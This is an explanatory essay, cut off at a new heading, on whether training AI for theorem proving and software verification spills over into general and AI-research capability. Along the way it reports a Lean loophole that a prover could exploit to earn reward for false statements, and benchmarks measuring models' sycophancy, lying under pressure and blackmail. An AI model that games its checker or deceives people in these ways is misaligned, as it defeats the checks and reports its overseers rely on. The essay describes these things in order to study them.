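In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training in any of the four raised the MATH500 score by between 18 and 26 points. Logic training, which used riddles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, raised it almost as much as mathematics training did. But mathematics training raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for logic training.

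The researchers hypothesize that reinforcement learning brings out skills the model acquired in pretraining. The pretraining text probably contained a lot of mathematics, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning made that knowledge more usable. It probably contained few riddles about liars, so the model had to learn to solve them from examples. On this account, mathematics has no special power to improve other skills, or at least the experiment provides no evidence of one.

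Yang and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, so this explanation is still a guess. Some of the improvement may be even more superficial. Their copies initially scored 8% to 11% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%, so many of the early answers must have been incomplete or in the wrong format. A model that learns to finish its answers properly will score higher without knowing any more science.

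Other experiments with small models fit the hypothesis. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, a skill close to checking proofs. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 13% to 55% with fine-tuning and to 65% with reinforcement learning, although the training included no examples from that set.

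A more direct way to look for hidden skill is to let a model try the same problem many times. Cheng and colleagues did this with CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. On a single attempt, Qwen3-14B solved 19.7% of them before mathematics training and 25.8% after. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the figures were 63.1% and 63.7%. Mathematics training made correct programs more frequent but barely increased the share of problems the model could solve at all. On the 2024 AIME, that share fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two of the 30 problems. On BoxNet, a task at which the model seldom succeeded before the training, it rose from 34% to 51%.

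The researchers also had a language model sort the answers to 240 questions by strategy, comparing 16 answers per question from before the training with 16 from after it. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a given distance apart. Before training, eight answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find an item. Six compared pairs of numbers one by one, and two used a third method. After mathematics training, all 16 used binary search. Across all 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear among the earlier ones, but 16 answers are too few to establish that the untrained model never uses it.

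Cheng and colleagues turn this picture into a mathematical model. The AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that training on one problem multiplies the probability of a strategy there by some factor f. On a new problem, the same strategy's probability changes in proportion to

(old probability) × f^c,

where c measures how much the two problems resemble each other in the AI's internal representation. One then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

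For example, suppose that training raises the use of a strategy from 20% to 40% on the practice problem, while use of the alternative falls from 80% to 60%. On a new problem with c = 0.5, use of the same strategy rises from 30% to about 41%. The score on the new problem goes up if the strategy works there and down if it is the wrong one, so the same mechanism can produce both transfer and forgetting. However, the model assumes a fixed stock of strategies from the start, so it cannot rule out that long training creates new ones.

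In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on ten trillion tokens while controlling the kinds of text. Pure program code improved programming but not general reasoning, and it competed with difficult mathematics. The benefits people often credit to code came instead from text that mixes code or mathematics with explanation. If the same holds for formal proofs, bare proofs may transfer less than proofs with commentary in ordinary language.

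Under the latent-skill explanation, some spillover may be redundant. If chat training brings out nearly as much coding ability as mathematics does, a developer who adds mathematics for protective reasons may add little coding ability to a model that would have had other post-training anyway. The gain should also stop once the model uses the hidden skill regularly. But a hidden skill is not reliable enough to count as already available. A program that a model gets right once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless someone can easily identify the correct attempt, so training that raises the rate to one in four is a real advance.

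### When one model teaches another

Developers often train one model on the judgments of another, a method called distillation. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), Li, Kong and colleagues studied a version in which the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model rates each token. Training then moves the student's probability for each of those tokens toward the teacher's.

Many of the teacher models had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Student models trained only on code, science or instruction-following prompts still improved at mathematics, in many cases approaching the teacher's level. Training on mathematics prompts also improved their coding. Mathematics problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved. The students were evidently learning a way of reasoning rather than particular answers.

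Such broad transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One 14-billion-parameter teacher was better at mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter one but produced a much weaker student, because its base model was different from the student's. Weaknesses also passed between related models. One teacher specialized in mathematics was worse at science than its student, and learning from it lowered the student's science score, even when the training used science questions.

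A student model can therefore gain its teacher's mathematical skill even when the training questions contain no mathematics. This matters most inside a single company, where a theorem prover and a general assistant are likely to share a base model. Keeping the prover separate can still work, as long as the company never uses it as a teacher.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The experiments so far mostly use short questions with a single answer. AI agents, which act over many steps with software tools, are closer to the systems that would do AI research. They also show transfer, though usually less. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in one simulated environment and tested them in others. The average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller agents and 3.4 for the larger, with losses in some cases. *Paying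 Less Generalization Tax* (2026) attributes part of the variation to the training environment, with agents gaining more elsewhere when it gives them rich information about its state and requires complex planning. A software verification environment would probably do both.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started with models that already reasoned at length and used mathematics problems to teach them to alternate between reasoning and tool use. Their scores on coding and science tests rose by up to 14.5%. This suggests that mathematics training can still improve other skills in models that have already been trained to reason.

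Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used the largest model in any of these experiments, with 122 billion weights, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, they trained it on 363 long tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software projects, still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more repairs out of 731. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks, rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in such results.

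After training, the model also ran a formal test in 73% of its software repairs, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. These habits would help with almost any engineering work, including building AI systems. The model may have copied them from Kimi K2.6, another company's model, instead of learning them from office work, because the researchers fine-tuned it on 3,000 of Kimi's successful attempts before reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran the full training only once.

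### From small models to AI research

None of these experiments used a leading company's best model, where transfer could be smaller or larger. Frontier models have already had extensive reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and other subjects. If transfer mostly brings out hidden skills, these models already have much of that gain. Gemma's small gains fit this expectation, though it is only one model. But a larger model may have more hidden skill to bring out, and longer training on harder problems might teach strategies that no pretraining text contains. The experiments with models of up to 72 billion weights showed no sign that transfer grows with size, but they used short answers and easy tests.

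Leading developers also train on many subjects, and subjects interact. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics set and trained for the same number of steps, the 2024 AIME score reached 46.2% instead of 33.1%. The order of subjects also matters. In the four-subject experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics before science raised the final science score by 2.5 points, while training on mathematics after science lowered it by 12.9. Results for mathematics alone are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same problems in the middle of a long and varied training program. At the frontier, mathematics training probably improves coding, but these results don't show by how much.

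The experiments also don't measure AI research ability, the skill that matters most for spillover. LiveCodeBench and CodeContests test short, self-contained programs. GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning in an exam format. SWE-Bench Pro comes closest, because AI researchers spend much of their time repairing code, but they also have to choose which experiments to run, wait for results and decide whether to believe them.

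A direct experiment would train one copy of a strong model on a protective task, such as proving theorems, and another on an ordinary mixture of tasks, using the same amount of computation for each. Both copies would then attempt AI research projects lasting hours or days. The second copy is essential because chat training can improve coding nearly as much as mathematics training does. Most of the experiments here compare a model only with the same model before training, so a gain that almost any training would have produced can be wrongly attributed to the protective work.

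## Can spillover be measured from how capabilities rise together?

Training experiments are expensive, and outsiders cannot run them on a leading company's best models, but benchmark scores are public for hundreds of models. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed a cheaper test, which checks whether a protective skill rises with general capability across existing models. If it does, they argue, progress on that skill may just be progress in general capability, and work on it should not count as protective. This test is useful, but it does not measure spillover.

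### Splitting truthfulness into parts

The proposal appeared in a series of online posts about how to choose safety research. The writers wanted researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, meaning broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning. In one of their examples, programs that classify photographs more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, or noticing that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. A researcher can therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But on the trend line in the posts, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on anomaly detection. Scoring higher requires a method that lifts a program above the line, and the writers counted only a rise above the line as progress in safety.

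They also showed how to divide a mixed goal by splitting truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If the model's internal knowledge points to Sydney and it answers "Sydney", it is honest but inaccurate. If its knowledge points to Canberra and it answers "Sydney" to please the user, it is both inaccurate and dishonest. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. They classed calibration and honesty as safety goals, and accuracy as a capability because it helps with research of every kind.

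### From many benchmarks to one capability score

The posts urged researchers to measure such differences rather than rely on intuition. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured them for dozens of models. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety advances.

They first put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

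They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If the same models do well on every benchmark, all the weights are positive, and the sum can serve as a general capability score. Here it captured 70.8% of the variance in the table.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on the same models, arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if the two rankings match, −100% if they are opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

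A small example with invented scores shows the calculation:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Capability score | Factual accuracy | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.93 | 35 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.12 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 0.12 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.93 | 75 | 65 |

The mathematics scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 22.4, so model A's score of 20 becomes (20 − 50) / 22.4 = −1.34. The same calculation gives −1.39 for its science score. With only two benchmarks that rise together, the first component always gives each a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.707. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.707 × (−1.34 − 1.39) = −1.93.

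For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Ranked from lowest to highest, A, B, C and D have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and accuracy ranks of 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. The honesty ranks are 2, 4, 1, 3. Their squared differences from the capability ranks add up to 10, so the correlation is zero. By the proposed test, a higher accuracy score would count as ordinary capability progress, and honesty would count as a separate goal.

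### Which safety benchmarks followed capability?

About half of the real safety benchmarks followed capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS (knowledge of everyday moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
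| MT-Bench (quality of conversation, used to measure alignment) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of different groups) | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (avoiding stereotypes) | 28.5% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harmful conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
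| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge tests tend to follow capability more closely than scores on behavior tests, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. On the biology test, lower safety scores for more capable models are almost built in, because a model gets a high safety score by answering incorrectly.

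Even the formula used to score a benchmark can change the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09, which is better, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

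TruthfulQA had the same defect as a test of honesty, since a model could do better on it by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. It gave a model a reason to state a falsehood, for example while drafting a press statement, and then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms. It counted a lie when the statement contradicted the model's neutral answers, and an inaccuracy when those answers contradicted the truth. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Evasive answers did not count as lies, so a model could score well on honesty by dodging the question. Still, the result supports the distinction between honesty and accuracy that the online posts had proposed on intuition.

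### The common factor in newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from early 2024 or before, and the strongest were in the class of Llama-3 70B. Newer models still show a dominant common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, including tests of paid professional work. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

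Part of this common factor reflects the fact that newer and larger models are better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores on 19 reasoning tasks for the number of weights in each model, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Leading companies seldom publish the size of their models, so others have adjusted for release date instead. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% in a set of 19 models. In Zhu's data, the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no fall. Much of the common factor remains after either adjustment, as expected, since companies also differ in money, data and skill at any given date.

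There are also hints that models are becoming more specialized. Krakauer found a weaker common factor among reasoning models, but that group had only four models. The research organization Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a second, much smaller component after the general one. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this second component, doing well on tasks for AI agents and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics.

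Correlations between safety and capability have been less stable than the common factor. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, and −0.16 when they enlarged the set to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 in 21 models and 0.34 in 41, whereas all three jailbreak tests in *Safetywashing* had correlated negatively with capability. The prompts differed, so the change may not be a trend. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

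Correlations from small samples are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The figures from 2024 are therefore best read as describing 26 models, and some of them would probably be different today.

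### Rising together without transfer

Even a stable correlation would not show that work on one skill improves another. Suppose four companies each build a chess program and a separate translation program, and richer companies buy more chips and data for both. The companies could then rank in the same order on both skills, a perfect rank correlation, even though the two programs share no weights and training one cannot change the other.

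A language model uses the same weights for many skills, so training on one could improve others, but a correlation between benchmark scores is not enough to show that this happened. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, developers work on each skill separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

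The training experiments show that two capabilities can be correlated across models even when training one does not improve the other. In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median rank correlation between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, is 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for tests in the same category. Yet supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made Qwen3-14B worse at coding, while reinforcement learning on the same problems made it better. The effect depended on the training method, which a correlation across finished models does not take into account.

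A high correlation between a protective skill and general capability supports a forecast that the skill will improve as developers build more capable models, even if no one works on it specifically. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion in *Safetywashing* and advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist as models grow. The correlation is a reason to expect less benefit from the protective work, since some of the gain would have come anyway, but it is not evidence that the work does harm. A developer who reads it as a sign of spillover counts a harm against the project that may not exist.

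The forecast can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with still larger models. Even a correct forecast doesn't settle whether the work is worth doing, because developing a defense sooner can still put it ahead of the threat. The proposed test would reject such work whenever the defensive skill rises with general capability, which seems too strict for a strategy that is about timing.

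Low correlations can understate spillover. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in 2024, but it makes a model easier to sell, so work on it can still cause spillover by the commercial route. According to the online posts, safety does have commercial value, but the effect is very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Correlations can also miss transfer between skills. If only a few developers train heavily on a protective skill, the many other differences between models may hide any effect on their models' other skills.

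### Measuring the cause

The posts had recommended something closer to a causal test, in which researchers who propose a safety method measure its effect on capabilities by comparing a model with and without it. Ren and colleagues trusted this practice less because researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Their main concern was misleading claims of safety progress, and a correlation across models works well for that purpose. Measuring spillover, however, requires comparing versions of the same model.

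Statistical methods can partly measure spillover from how capabilities rise together. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make two skills rise together without either affecting the other. After controlling for it, they infer causal links between a few underlying capabilities. But the inference depends on their assumption that benchmark scores are weighted sums of those capabilities.

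The experiment outlined earlier, which trains one copy of a model only on the protective skill and another on ordinary tasks, needs fewer assumptions. Researchers should also test the original model, repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance, and try different amounts of training, because real transfer should usually grow with more training until it levels off.

Suppose the original model solves 30% of a set of AI engineering problems. After training on proofs it solves 38%, and the copy with ordinary training solves 36%. The transfer from proofs is eight percentage points, but the additional spillover depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If the developer would have used ordinary training, the protective project added two points. If the computers would have stood idle, it added all eight. If a competitor was about to release a model that solves 45%, the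 project may have added almost nothing to what the world's most capable AI can do. The experiment can establish the transfer, but judging how much of it was redundant also requires evidence about the plans of developers and their competitors.

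## Does progress in theorem proving and software verification speed up AI research?

Building better AI theorem provers probably also makes AI somewhat better at AI research, because proving theorems is similar to programming and companies now use the same general models for both. But proving has much less in common with the parts of AI research that no program can check quickly, such as choosing which experiments to run. Formal verification otherwise looks like an ideal protective technology, because an attacker gains little from a proof that someone else's program is safe, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce.

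### What a proof covers

Programmers often look for security flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and recording which ones crash it. A proof can cover all possible inputs at once, while fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them, since the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes trying to break a verified program. Ten AI agents had written a new version of zlib, a common compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs so that Claude would not learn of them and give up early, then had Claude test the code with standard fuzzing tools. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified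 code.

It found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file that declares a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program depends on and that the proofs assume is correct.

The specification can also be too weak. The theorem about compression, taken alone, would hold for a pair of programs that copied the data unchanged. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the two bugs in the zlib experiment support their argument.

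A good specification can help defenders a lot. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on the seL4 proofs, completed a proof that the kernel stops applications from learning information without authorization on AArch64, a common type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). Earlier proofs had shown that the code meets its specification and that applications cannot alter data without authorization. If the proofs' stated assumptions hold, an attacker who takes over a car's music player cannot use it to reach the brakes through the kernel.

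Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. According to Anthropic, verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof together, and estimates that a second attempt would take fewer than ten. The group wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

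Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes. The team turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test runs part of a library on one input after another, while the theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked Claude's proofs.

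Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs are 180 million lines long. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. If all of them had worked on the proofs full-time for a month, the 239 test programs would have taken about one and a quarter person-years.

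The two efforts proved different things, however. A program that calculates a wrong answer and exits normally can satisfy the no-crash theorem, whereas the seL4 proofs cover what the kernel does. The new proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a modeled RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the chosen tests never reach. The project is therefore good evidence that AI has made one useful kind of verification much cheaper, but weaker evidence about the cost of proving a whole system secure.

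Google DeepMind took on a harder specification the following month. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs about the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging service Signal. They show, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. People guided an AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own. Readers who trust Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check of the proofs, need to examine only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

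Attackers can make some use of verification. A failed proof attempt may point to a real flaw, and Claude found bugs in the open-source libraries that had gone unnoticed for years. Anyone could run the same process on software they want to break into. But once the owner has fixed the program and finished the proof, that kind of flaw is gone, within the limits of the theorem, however good the attacker's tools become. Ordinary flaw-finding can't give this assurance, because another flaw may always remain. There is therefore a strong case that verification is defense-dominant, provided owners install the verified versions.

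### How a model learns to prove theorems

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, describe the training of two small provers with 7 billion weights each. The training loop has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a statement. They started with mathematics problems in ordinary language and had another model translate them into Lean. They kept those that the prover solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts, which left 3,800 statements for one prover and 1,700 for the other.
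2. The prover reasons about the statement in words and writes a proof. It makes 24 separate attempts at each statement.
3. Lean checks each proof. If it rejects one, the prover receives the error message, reasons about what went wrong and tries again.
4. The training program gives a high reward for a proof that Lean accepts and a low one for a proof that it rejects. A small additional reward encourages the right format.
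5. The training algorithm updates the weights in favor of the better attempts.

One of the statements is that 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1 equals 100,000. A person might notice that the left side is the expansion of (11 − 1)⁵. The prover could use this or tell Lean to do the arithmetic. Any valid proof earns the same reward, so nobody has to supply a reference solution.

In the last step, the algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same statement by calculating its advantage:

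advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose Lean accepts 6 of the 24 proofs, and each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If all 24 attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are identical, and the algorithm leaves the statement out of the update.

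This training produced modest gains, because both models were already strong provers. The better one solved 78.2% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard formal mathematics benchmark, when allowed 128 attempts at each. That was two percentage points more than before.

Lean can also give more detailed feedback than whether a whole proof is correct. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports to score the tactics before the first error differently from those after it. One prover's MiniF2F score rose from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, but its score on a university-level set did not improve. Ji and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward and saw no benefit. A reward based only on whether the whole proof is correct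 seems to provide most of the benefit.

### Why a proof checker is such a good source of reward

A proof checker is fast. Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds per proof during training, while a mathematician might need days to check a difficult one. A proof checker is also hard to fool. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that invented steps do no harm in a proof script because the checker will reject them and the AI can try again. A human judge, or a reward model that imitates one, can accept an invalid argument because it is persuasive.

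Even so, a checker can have loopholes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean appeared to accept. When asked for one byte from a position far past the end of a text, Lean's logical rules gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the entire text. Trail of Bits used the two answers to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's kernel was sound, but the proof used an option that also relies on the compiler being correct.

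If a prover discovered such a trick during training, it could earn the reward for every statement, including false ones, and the algorithm would make the trick more common. Developers can prevent this particular trick because Lean can list the extra assumptions behind a proof. Axiom, a company that used AI to verify cryptographic software, also checks that its agent proved the intended theorem without changing it. With these precautions, a proof checker is about as reliable as any automatic source of reward.

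### What carries over to code and AI research?

The training algorithm needs only a score, so a developer can replace Lean with a set of software tests and train a model to program in the same way. Some of a prover's skill probably carries over too, because proving and programming both involve breaking a goal into parts, reading error messages and fixing mistakes. Lean is itself a programming language. Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems has already improved coding in several experiments, and formal proofs are closer to code than those problems are.

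Verification projects can also produce a large supply of programming tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code, automatically generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy, and grades a model's translation and proof. In a test on 1,276 statements from a textbook, models completed 97% on their own. People solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Because the tool generates the theorem from the code, creating each new task takes no human effort. A company could use such a system to verify software or to train its next coding model.

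AI research as a whole is harder to fit into the loop because it has no checker like Lean. Suppose a new training method takes a week to test. In that week, a single copy of Lean could check about 40,000 proofs at 15 seconds each. The experiment's result is also less certain than a proof check, since a small improvement may be due to chance or disappear in a larger model. Software verification doesn't remove this problem, because a program can meet its specification and still run a badly designed experiment.

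Verification could also speed up AI research by reducing the need for people to review code. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people check it. If human review is the bottleneck at a company whose models write most of its code, proofs that are easy to produce would let it move faster. They would also catch errors that could make its systems unsafe, so the same improvement would help with both protection and speed. The effect is probably largest for shared code, such as the software that runs training across thousands of chips, because few researchers would write a formal specification for a script they plan to use once.

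### Specialists or general models?

Ji and colleagues started from Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two specialist provers that were among the strongest of 2025. Even so, their work was not fully separate from general models. The larger Kimina prover started from Qwen2.5-72B, and Ji and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct failed proofs for use as training examples.

General models then became strong provers themselves. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, an agent for ordinary programming, was surprisingly good at using proof checkers. It completed many complex steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500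 intermediate results. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

Axiom and Theorem also used general frontier models and added software to check and organize the work. AlphaProof Code is a more specialized system, at least in how it organizes its agents. These cases show that a company no longer needs a specialized system to verify important software. They are not enough to rank the two approaches, and a specialized system may still be cheaper or better for some problems.

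Spillover is more likely when a company trains a general model on proofs than when it builds a separate prover. If Anthropic trains Claude on proofs, any improvement in reasoning or coding goes directly into the model that its researchers use. With a separate prover, the company would have to transfer the skill deliberately, for example by training Claude on the prover's outputs.

But training a model to write better research code may also make it a better prover, even if the company didn't aim for that. Some of the protective benefit would then arrive anyway, which weakens the case for special training on proofs. Using an existing model to write proofs also avoids spillover, since it does not change the model's weights. The work on the 123 libraries cannot have improved Claude's other skills unless Anthropic later trained a model on the proofs or on the attempts that led to them. Defenders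 who need more verified software can often get it by paying to run existing models, without training a better prover.

### Does a faster way to multiply matrices make training cheaper?

A proof could also speed up AI research through the result it establishes. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, where matrices are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. Over several decades, mathematicians reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually.

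Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. OpenAI had published a method with this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result independently. The November paper added the matching lower bound, which shows that no method can have a smaller exponent, and it includes a Lean formalization of the exponent.

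For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. That looks like a thousandfold saving, but the exponent describes only how the work grows as the matrices get larger. The actual number of operations also includes a constant factor. If the constant is K times larger for the new method than for the usual one, the new method needs fewer operations only when

n^0.75 > K, or equivalently n > K^(4/3).

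With K = 10, the new method would be faster for matrices with more than about 22 rows. With K = 1,000, the matrices would need more than 10,000 rows, and with K = 1,000,000, more than 100 million. Matrices in large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. K cannot be inferred from the exponent, and earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice.

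Hardware also makes speedups harder to achieve. AI chips have circuits designed for the usual method, which they apply to small blocks of low-precision numbers. Faster methods generally replace multiplications with additional sums and intermediate results, which the chip has to store and move. They can also increase rounding errors. A method that halves the operations on paper may therefore save no time. And if multiplication takes 80% of training time, doubling its speed cuts the total by only 40%.

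The exponent therefore gives no reason to expect cheaper training soon. Any practical gain would have to come from October's method or a later one, since the November proof sets a lower bound, which does not make anything faster. The proof also rules out some of the improvement researchers had hoped for. An exponent of 2 with the same constant would have cut the work of multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows by another factor of ten.

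Ordinary engineering has produced more immediate gains. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model made more than 30 AI models for biology run about four times faster on average, in under four weeks. These are much smaller targets than a frontier training run, and the work sped up the use of finished models, not their training. Still, rewriting AI software to run faster is a regular part of AI research. It also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can compare the old and new versions' outputs and time both. A prover's skill at such work probably matters more for spillover than the theorems it proves.

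### How much AI research does AI already do?
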